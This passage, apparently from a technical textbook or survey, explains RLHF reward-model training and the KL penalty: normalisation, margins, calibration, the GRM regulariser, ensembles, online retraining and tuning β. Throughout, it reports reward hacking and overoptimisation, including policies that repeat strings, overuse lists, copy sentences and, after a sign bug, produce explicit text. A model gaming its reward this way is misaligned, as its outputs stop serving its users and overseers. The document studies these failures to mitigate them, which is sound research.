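### Normalising and centring the scores

Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. If the scores have mean m and standard deviation s, this can be done without a new layer by dividing the head's weights w by s and replacing its bias b with (b − m)/s. When they retrained the reward model during a run, normalisation also kept the scores on the same scale, so a given β continued to set the same balance between reward and KL penalty.

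Normalising across prompts has a weakness, however, because the variance includes arbitrary differences between prompts as well as useful differences between responses. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompts' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the total standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Normalising then shrinks the standard deviation within each prompt from 1 to about 0.45, so the same β makes the KL penalty more than twice as strong relative to the reward.

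Centring terms act while the reward model is being fitted. A common one adds a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss. This pulls the middle of each pair toward zero and leaves the gap alone. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead penalises r_chosen² + r_rejected², which also limits the scale, as a little algebra shows:

r_chosen² + r_rejected² = ½ (r_chosen + r_rejected)² + ½ (r_chosen − r_rejected)²

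With a penalty weight of 0.1, even a pair with a perfectly consistent label settles at a gap of about 1.6.

Hong and colleagues tested a penalty on the square of the average score in each batch. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes pairs with subtle differences. As the penalty increased to its largest setting, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 70.0%. The researchers argue that the hard pairs matter more, citing earlier evidence that accuracy on them best predicts how well the resulting policy performs.

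They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a milder setting of the penalty. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers, its length-adjusted win rate was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Its answers were 39% shorter. The reduction in length is more striking than the gain in win rate, which is small and starts from a low base.

The explanation for these effects is less certain. Hong and colleagues attribute them to a smaller spread in the lengths of the hidden states, which they measured. But a penalty on the batch average does not directly limit the gap between the two scores in a pair, since scores of +50 and −50 average to zero. The gradient they give is proportional to each response's own score, which would fit a penalty on squared scores instead. Over many random batches, their penalty mainly limits the overall average and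 the offsets between prompts.

Other results for centring are weaker. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tried penalty weights up to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default recipe. Xie and colleagues also found no gain from the batch penalty on a smaller model.

### Margins and label smoothing

Some labellers also record how much better the preferred response is. Llama 2's developers used this information to set a margin m, which they subtracted from the score gap Δ, giving a loss of −ln σ(Δ − m). If the labeller rated one response 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3, and the scores need a gap of 4 to reach the loss that a gap of 1 would give without the margin. Margins therefore push scores further apart where labellers saw large differences. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements. A variant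 multiplies the loss by m, so that clear preferences count for more.

Label smoothing assumes that a small fraction α of the labels are wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) ln σ(Δ) − α ln σ(−Δ)

With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted preference is 90%. At larger gaps, the gradient reverses and pulls the scores closer together, so the scale cannot grow without limit.

Xie and colleagues compared these methods with their own, NormBT, which gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are closer together. They fitted Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to 80,000 comparisons and measured its percentage accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

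| Loss | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 75.41 | 72.25 |
| Margin subtracted from the gap | 72.98 | 71.23 |
| Margin as a weight on the loss | 78.09 | 72.53 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 72.28 | 69.95 |
| Penalty on the batch average | 74.40 | 72.23 |
| NormBT | 80.71 | 73.57 |

Most of the average accuracies are within about a point of the plain loss. NormBT's average gain over Bradley–Terry was 1.46 ± 0.61 points when the comparison was repeated with five random seeds and half the data, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Its gain on reasoning was larger, at 5.16 points. Label smoothing did worst, and the paper's explanation is that it weakens updates that were already small. However, accuracy is a poor test of the methods that control scale, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change accuracy.

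### Calibration

Calibration depends on scale. For pairs where a calibrated reward model predicts a 73% preference, people choose the favoured response 73% of the time. Doubling the model's scores would raise those predictions to 88%, but people would still choose the favoured response 73% of the time.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's scores for four responses into probabilities, using the same formula as the four-way loss. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because one small slip can make such an answer completely wrong.

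Engineers can correct a poor scale after fitting. *WildReward* (2026) converts the score gap Δ into a confidence using σ(aΔ + b), fitting a and b on half of a set of benchmark pairs. On the other half, the predicted confidence differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. Because a rescales the gap, this result shows that larger gaps go with more reliable predictions, but not that the original scale was right.

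A calibrated scale would also make β easier to interpret. A reward gap of 0.1 would then correspond to a preference of 52.5%, so β = 0.1 would mean that one extra nat of KL divergence is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least that much. Normalising the scores to variance 1 usually makes this interpretation invalid. If calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 3, normalising them shrinks a gap of 2.94, which corresponds to a 95% preference, to 0.98, which would correspond to 73%.

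## Keeping the reward model accurate as text and weights change

Training a reward model can damage the hidden states it uses to score unfamiliar text from the policy. One cause is the new reward head, whose weights start out random. The first updates to the backbone move its hidden states along those weights, a direction that has nothing to do with quality.

### How a new head distorts the backbone

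*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem in image classifiers, where engineers also put a new head on a pretrained network. The problem appears even in a model with two inputs and one feature. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to learn to multiply the feature by 1. But x₂ is zero in every training example.

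If engineers freeze the feature and train only the head, the head's weight goes to 1 and the output is right for every input. If they instead train both together in very small steps, with the head's weight starting at zero, the feature's coefficient on x₁ rises from 1 to 1.27 and the head's weight stops at 0.79. The product of the two is 1, so the model's output is right for all the training examples. The coefficient on x₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the model gives 0.79 for the input (0, 1) instead of the correct value, 1.

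Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result for linear networks whose training data leave some input directions uncovered. If the pretrained features are good and the head starts at random or zero, the error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed level throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. They propose training the head alone first and then the whole network. In the example, the head's weight would already be 1 when full training began, so no weights would need to change.

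They tested this on ten image tasks where the test images differed from the training images, such as testing on photographs after training on sketches. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| What trains | Familiar kinds of image | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Real networks fit the theory only loosely. On one animal-recognition task, training the whole network moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167, whereas the two-input model predicts no movement in the unfamiliar direction. Training the head first cut both figures to about 0.001.

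Reward models show the same damage, but mainly when comparisons are scarce. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models based on gemma-2B-it, a 2-billion-parameter Google model tuned to follow instructions. They tested them on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data. After 8,000 training comparisons, a reward model with a frozen backbone was right on 68.8% of the pairs, and one with a trainable backbone on 65.1%. On a second unfamiliar set, human judgments of answers to the MT-Bench questions, the two did equally well. With 40,000 comparisons, the trainable backbone was ahead on both sets. Freezing the backbone prevents distortion, but with more data it loses more accuracy than it preserves. Yang and colleagues did not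 compare against Kumar's two-step method.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang and colleagues' own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), lets the backbone train but gives it a second task. It keeps the language-model head that engineers normally discard and places the reward head beside it, on the same hidden states. The reward head learns from the comparisons while the language-model head goes on learning to produce text:

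loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss

The reward loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and α is 0.01 by default. If an update makes the hidden states less useful for predicting text, the text-generation loss rises, and training on that loss counteracts the change. GRM needs no additional data because its text comes from the responses in the comparisons. Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifiers, described earlier, also combined scoring with text prediction.

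The text-generation loss has three forms. Two come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model's probabilities to human comparisons without a separate reward model. In the formulas below, π is the probability from the language-model head being trained, ρ is the probability from the frozen base model, and y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses. The constant β is 0.1. The last column shows an example in which the base model's log probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses were −50 and −48, and training has moved both to −49.

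| Form | Text-generation loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a reference model | −ln σ(β ln [π(y_c)/ρ(y_c)] − β ln [π(y_r)/ρ(y_r)]) | 0.598 |
| DPO without a reference model | −ln σ(β ln [π(y_c)/π(y_r)]) | 0.693 |
| Chosen responses only | −ln σ(β ln π(y_c)) | 4.907 |

Of the three forms, only DPO with a reference model includes a KL penalty against the base model, and the penalty is implicit. The loss has no separate KL term, but its formula is derived from an objective that has one, with weight β. The other two forms use the base model only as a starting point. Training on chosen responses keeps the hidden states useful for writing text, but also lets the model's predictions move toward the style of those responses.

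Yang and colleagues derive the losses by fitting the reward model against an imagined policy that exploits it under a KL penalty. They then replace that policy with an ordinary language-model head, which breaks the exact link between the reward and the policy. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

### What GRM gained

The main test used up to 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, with ties counting as half, as defined in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). Guessing would therefore score 50%.

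| Reward model on gemma-2B-it | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 40,000 pairs | MT-Bench, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 68.6 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.2 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO with a reference model | 71.6 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without a reference model | 76.6 | 79.7 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
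| GRM, chosen responses only | 78.7 | 79.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 |

On HHH-Alignment, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary reward model trained on 400,000. The gains on MT-Bench were smaller, and the ensemble did slightly better than GRM there when both were trained on 400,000 pairs. On held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback itself, GRM's default form scored only slightly higher than the ordinary model with the larger training set, 73.2% against 72.1%. Most of the benefit came on unfamiliar text, as the distortion theory would predict.

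The KL tie does not explain these results. With 40,000 pairs, the form that includes it was the weakest of the three and gained 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment, while training on chosen responses gained 8.4. Yang and colleagues made the chosen-response form their default, which also avoids keeping a reference model in memory.

That form is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a response as improbable as the one in the example, −ln σ(β ln π) nearly equals −β ln π, so the effective weight of −ln π in the total loss is α × β, or 0.001. When Yang and colleagues used the ordinary loss −ln π with a weight of 0.001, HHH-Alignment accuracy was 80.2% with 400,000 pairs and 80.7% with 40,000. Raising the weight to 0.005 cut accuracy with 40,000 pairs to 72.4%, so the method is simple but sensitive to this weight.

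Another experiment helps separate the effect of protecting the hidden states from the effect of learning what good answers look like. Yang and colleagues replaced the chosen responses with an equal amount of general pretraining text. With 400,000 pairs, this text worked about as well as the chosen responses, scoring 79.2%. With 40,000, it scored 74.5%, achieving half of GRM's gain over the ordinary model. General text contains no information about which answers people prefer, so this half probably comes from preserving what the model learned in pretraining. The rest may come from practice on the chosen answers.

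The default GRM also has a larger reward head than the ordinary model, with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. To check whether the larger head caused the gain, the researchers tested GRM with a linear head on RewardBench. Using Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model and 400,000 pairs, average accuracy was 76.3% for the ordinary reward model, 77.6% for GRM with the larger head and 79.5% for GRM with the linear one. With 40,000 pairs, the ordinary model fell to 68.2% and linear GRM only to 78.3%. On the 2-billion-parameter model with 400,000 pairs, linear GRM's advantage over simpler methods nearly disappeared: it averaged 71.5%, compared with 71.0% for an ensemble and 70.6% for label smoothing.

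These experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This already limits how far the backbone can move, so training every weight is a harder test. Yang and colleagues trained every weight of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a larger public dataset and reached 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same backbone and data.

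### GRM under optimisation

A reward model that is more accurate on fixed pairs does not necessarily produce a better policy, so Yang and colleagues also optimised against their reward models. Instead of human judges, they used a gold model, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. It labelled 20,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models that were smaller or less thoroughly trained. The gold model then scored the responses that the proxies rated highly.

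Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Yang and colleagues varied n from 1 to 405, for a KL divergence of up to 5 nats from the unfiltered model. With proxies built on Mistral 7B, responses selected with GRM gained about 1.5 points of gold score, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. Beyond 4 nats, some of the ordinary model's gold scores fell while its proxy scores kept rising.

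PPO exploited the ordinary reward models more severely. Gold scores under those models began to fall early in training, whereas the gold score under GRM rose along with its proxy score. The researchers had set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so the difference came from the reward models alone. GPT-4o compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With the 2-billion-parameter reward model backbone, it preferred the GRM-trained policy on 68 prompts and the policy trained with an ordinary reward model on 27. With the 7-billion-parameter backbone, the counts were 73 and 21. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterwards.

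The PPO runs support the conclusion that GRM delays overoptimisation, but they made only one pass over 20,000 prompts, and longer training might still have exposed flaws in GRM. The gold model is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, so it may share some errors with the 7-billion-parameter proxies, and its scores would not reveal those shared errors.

### Other ties to the base model, and later work

Engineers can also keep the weights themselves near their starting values. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) describes a model that both writes responses and scores them with a reward head. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, which can erase what the model has learned. The paper's "prior regularization" instead pulls the weights toward those of the supervised model. This restrains all changes to the weights, including useful ones, while GRM's loss resists only changes that make text prediction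 worse.

No later method for regularising a scalar reward model has clearly replaced GRM. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, still includes an 8-billion-parameter GRM among its 24 configurations, along with the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. The large gain between Skywork's first and second versions, noted earlier, suggests that better training data can matter more than a regulariser.

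Much of the newer work replaces or supplements the scalar head. The abbreviation GRM now often means "generative reward model", as in *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). *GRAM* (2025) reports that generative reward models generalised better than discriminative ones, the family that includes scalar heads, even when the discriminative models had added generalisation methods. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) found that a scalar model reproduced the rankings in its training distribution better than a generative one did, but overfitted and did worse on unfamiliar data. The paper's design trains a generator to write reasoning that helps a scalar model score the response, and it reached 82.8% on RM-Bench.

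### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which are expected to make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fitted five models to the same comparisons, varying only the head's random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This made-up example uses a multiple of 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests.

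| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by one model | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 3.8 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Same score from all | 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The mean favours the response that one model overrates, while the two conservative rules favour the other response. The conservative rules require the models to share a zero point. Bradley–Terry fitting leaves that point arbitrary, so one model's score could be the lowest merely because its zero point differs. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a centring term to the loss.

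Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxy reward models with as few as 7 million parameters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by about 30% over single models. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but the conservative rules for combining scores did not.

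Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to substantially lower its final gold score. An ensemble therefore allows a much weaker KL penalty, but some penalty is still needed.

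Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, using human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses.

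An ensemble is therefore more useful if its members differ in pretraining. On summarisation with the 3-billion-parameter models, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the supervised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%. A larger reward model fitted to the same comparisons judged the summaries, so all three win rates may be too high. After reinforcement learning, a separate language-model judge detected more reward hacking than this larger reward model did. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times for a gain of a few percentage points.

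Even pretraining the ensemble's reward models separately did not remove the errors that all of them shared. When a helpful assistant was trained, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the source. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members of an ensemble disagree usefully about borderline cases, but that far from the training data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which makes the variance between their scores small where the reward is least reliable.

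*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why averaging reward models works in some cases and fails in others. Suppose engineers average n reward models from independent runs of the same training process, and the policy exactly maximises that average minus a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's real quality approaches that of a policy trained on the process's long-run average reward. The paper's bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. If the long-run average overrates lists, adding models only brings the policy closer to one that writes too many lists. The constant in the bound can also grow exponentially as the KL penalty's weight, β, decreases, so the guarantee is of little use when β is very small.

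Ensembles also take more compute, since every member has to be trained and then run on every response. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single reward model instead. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that estimates requiring less compute can miss the same errors as ensembles unless they account for how far a response is from the training data.

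### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

New human comparisons can correct an error that every existing reward model shares. In online training, labellers compare responses from the current policy, and engineers refit the reward model on these comparisons during reinforcement learning, whereas in offline training all the comparisons come from the original model.

Ziegler and colleagues tried both. In the online runs, which included the 19 retrainings mentioned earlier, they collected new labels fastest at the beginning, scheduling three quarters of them for the first half. Each retraining used all the labels collected so far but started from the original language model with a new random head. Any distortion from the head could therefore recur each time but not accumulate across retrainings.

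In the paper's table of human evaluations, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the offline policy's by 64% to 36%. The introduction gives 71% for the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference. The table is the better source because it includes the method, in which three labellers voted on each of 1,024 posts. On news articles, the online policy won by 65% to 35%. Online training made almost no difference on the two style tasks, where the split was 50% to 50% for cheerful continuations and 52% to 48% for vivid description.

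The summarisation results favour online training, but each comes from a single pair of training runs, and results may vary widely between runs. On the Reddit posts, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost 40% to 60% to one trained with 30,000, which is hard to explain except as noise. It would take several runs of each method to tell how much of the gap between online and offline training is noise.

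Fresh labels also cannot correct the labellers' own mistakes. Labellers preferred the online policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the policy mostly copied sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Labellers' standards could also shift during training. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used ratings from 1 to 10, the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the policy's new outputs. Comparisons don't need a fixed scale, but labellers can still change what they look for.

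*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model's information about the policy without waiting for human feedback. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states as an additional input, which changes as the policy does. The paper shows that responses with similar hidden states in the policy's deeper layers tend to have similar rewards and the same preference label, so the hidden states plausibly carry information about quality. This correlation may weaken once training rewards the policy for producing hidden states that score well.

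## The KL penalty in the policy's reward

The KL penalty leaves the reward model as it is and makes it costly for the policy to drift toward text that the reward model overrates. From each response's score, the training program subtracts an amount that depends on how much more probable the policy makes that response than the reference model does:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

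Here r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the reference model, which appears as ρ in earlier formulas. The average log ratio over many of the policy's responses approximates the reverse KL divergence, so the program doesn't have to sum over all possible responses. The plain log ratio is the simplest of several estimates that programs use.

The penalty becomes a bonus when the policy gives a response a lower probability than the reference model does. These bonuses cannot outweigh the penalties on average, because the mean penalty over the policy's own responses is never below zero.

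### One charge per token

A response's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so the program can apply the KL penalty to each token separately and add the reward model's score at the last one. The table shows a three-token response with a score of 2.0 and β = 0.1.

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference model's probability | Log ratio | KL part of the reward | Score | Token's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
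| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | −0.069 | 0 | −0.069 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | −0.069 | 0 | −0.069 |
| 3 (end) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Whole response | 0.18 | 0.045 | 1.386 | −0.139 | 2.0 | 1.861 |

The policy makes this response four times as probable as the reference model does, so the log-ratio is ln 4, or 1.386. The third token adds nothing to it because both models give that token the same probability.

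*Back to Basics* (2024) points out that the KL part is the only non-zero part of the reward on every token except the last. This arrangement has changed little since 2019, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the usual one. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both set the discount factor to 1, so a reward counts the same however late it comes, and the token rewards add up to exactly R.

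Splitting the penalty across tokens makes the updates more precise. PPO adjusts each token's probability based on the reward from that token onward, which in the example is 1.861 for the first token, 1.931 for the second and 2.0 for the third. If the whole penalty came at the end, the third token would also get 1.861, which includes the penalties for the first two tokens, and the value head would have to learn to subtract them.

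Huang and colleagues, in their guide to OpenAI's 2019 code, work through the calculation for GPT-2 on the text "usually, he would". At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so every log ratio is zero. After one update, the log ratios of the three tokens after "usually" are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With a score of 0.4 added to the last token and the code's initial β of 0.15, the token rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The first two tokens get small positive rewards because the policy now makes them less probable than before. The guide's formula lacks the minus sign before β, so a program written from it would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

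Both sets of probabilities must also account for the sampling temperature. OpenAI sampled story continuations at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing the language-model head's raw outputs by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities. This makes likely tokens even more likely. When Huang and colleagues left out the division when computing the log probabilities in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

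### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the policy's responses varied, coherent, on topic, and within the range where the reward model is valid. Stiennon and colleagues wanted it to keep responses varied and within that range.

The link to variety comes from splitting the KL divergence into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + average of ln π_ref(y | x)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, the average of −ln π(y | x). It is zero if the policy always gives the same response and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The other term is higher when the reference model also assigns high probability to the policy's text, so the penalty favors both variety and ordinary text.

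Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.25. A policy that always gives the same answer has a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which reduces its reward by 0.139 when β is 0.1. Its total reward is higher than that of a policy that leaves the four answers equally likely only if the chosen answer scores more than 0.139 above the average of the four. Without the penalty, any advantage would be enough, including one that came from noise in the labels.

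The validity argument assumes that the reward model learned from the kind of text the reference model writes. Lambert notes that the reverse KL becomes large when the policy often writes text that the reference model almost never would. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the reward model's training distribution. That distribution only approximately matches the reference model's text, though. Stiennon and colleagues also collected comparisons of human-written summaries and of samples from later policies, so their reward model had learned from some text that the penalty discouraged.

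Coherence mattered most in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks. They asked labellers which continuation was happiest or most vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty for everything else a reader would want from a story. The penalty was therefore part of the definition of a good answer, and would have been needed even with a perfect reward model for style.

Later researchers also describe the penalty as a way to preserve the model's existing abilities. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists this purpose alongside preventing reward hacking. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of old skills closely followed the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, with an R² of 0.96. Ouyang and colleagues applied a KL penalty at every token when training InstructGPT, but the model's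 scores on public language benchmarks still fell, so they added a term to the objective that rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

### Choosing the reference model

The reference model determines which text the KL penalty discourages. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained GPT-2. For the style tasks, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so that the penalty favored text resembling fiction. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used their supervised models, and Lambert describes an instruction-tuned model as the most common choice.

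If the reference is a pretrained model, the policy can incur a large KL penalty just for doing the task. Suppose the pretrained model responds to a post with a proper summary only 1% of the time. A policy that always writes one must then have a KL divergence of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from it. With a supervised reference that writes a proper summary 90% of the time, the minimum is only 0.1 nats, which leaves more of the permitted divergence for writing better summaries. The policy also inherits the supervised model's habits, good and bad, because the penalty discourages any departure from them.

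Ziegler and colleagues' summarization results suggest how much the choice of reference model matters. Policies trained directly from the pretrained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. With a supervised stage first, the figures were 6% and 30%. The policies that copied less made more errors. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each policy and judged 26 accurate for the one trained directly from the pretrained model, but only 11 for the one with a supervised stage. Because the policy in this method starts as a copy of the reference model, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the starting weights.

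Developers who repeat the pipeline have to choose a reference model for each round. *Safe RLHF* (2023) used the supervised model Alpaca-7B as the reference in the first round and the policy from the first round as the reference in the second. Changing the reference between rounds lets the policy move further from the original model than the penalty in a single round would allow. Some methods also replace the reference during a run.

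The reference model also has to be run on every response. In Lambert's sample code, the policy generates a response token by token, then the policy and the reference model each process the finished text in one pass to get the probabilities of its tokens. This extra pass is much quicker than generation because it handles all the tokens at once. The reference model never changes, so it needs no memory for gradients, but its weights still take up memory. At two bytes per weight, a 6.7-billion-parameter model occupies about 13 gigabytes. Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, a reward model and a value network of equal size, plus the supervised reference model. Their reinforcement learning run at 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days, though they do not say how much of that the reference model added.

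### Setting β

The simplest method is to keep β fixed. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tried values from 0.01 to 0.05 and settled on a weaker penalty for its larger reward models, 0.0325 instead of 0.05. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) notes that Anthropic used only 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. That result is weak evidence about larger values, especially since the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores.

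With a fixed β, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the policies hard to compare. For the style tasks they therefore let a controller adjust β to reach the targets mentioned earlier, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. After each batch of responses, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the current KL divergence by averaging the log ratios of the responses.
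2. Subtract the target and divide by the target, which gives the relative error.
3. Limit the error to between −0.2 and 0.2.
4. Multiply β by 1 + 0.1 × the error.

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 13, the relative error is 0.3. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%, for example from 0.15 to 0.153. At 9 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Since no batch can change β by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 batches, which is still quick in a run of about 1,950 batches (2 million episodes at 1,024 per batch).

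When training starts, the divergence is zero, so the error is at its lower limit and β falls by 2% per batch until the policy gets near the target. Fifty such batches would reduce β from 0.15 to about 0.055. The controller therefore weakens the penalty while the policy is still close to the reference model and strengthens it only if the divergence exceeds the target.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* uses a fixed β and reports that most recent implementations have also dropped the controller. A fixed β sets the penalty per nat, so the final distance depends on how much reward the policy can gain by moving. The controller instead varies β to keep the distance near a chosen target. Neither method establishes how far the policy can safely go, so someone has to inspect the responses either way.

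### Training without the penalty, and with the sign reversed

When trained without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment policy wrote the "easily easily easily" strings mentioned earlier. Their paper shows two continuations for each of three story openings, and all six are the same string. The policy's output was no longer grammatical or varied, and it no longer responded to the prompt.

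They also tried an entropy bonus in place of the penalty, with a target of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is equivalent to choosing among about 3.5 equally likely tokens at each position. The continuations now differed from each other, but they were strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". Both policies had a mean score of about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. The entropy bonus failed because it supplies only the H(π) part of the KL split given above and omits the term that rewards text the reference model finds probable. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that entropy bonuses were also very sensitive to their settings and to implementation details, and that even a well-configured one had no obvious advantage over the KL penalty.

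The penalty does not guarantee good prose, however. When Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2019 summarisation result, one policy answered a long post about family troubles mainly by repeating "We're dating now". The response scored 2.09 and had a log ratio of 19.45 nats. Its total reward was 1.50, which implies a β of about 0.03, so the penalty took less than 0.6 off the score. Repetition probably adds little to the penalty, because a language model gives a sentence a higher probability once the text already contains it several times.

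A programming error at OpenAI showed that the penalty can keep text natural even when the goal is wrong. While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of r − βL, where L is the log ratio, would give −r + βL, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and would normally produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term and left −r − βL. As a result, the policy was trained to get the lowest possible scores while staying close to natural language.

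The researchers had instructed labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, similar to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

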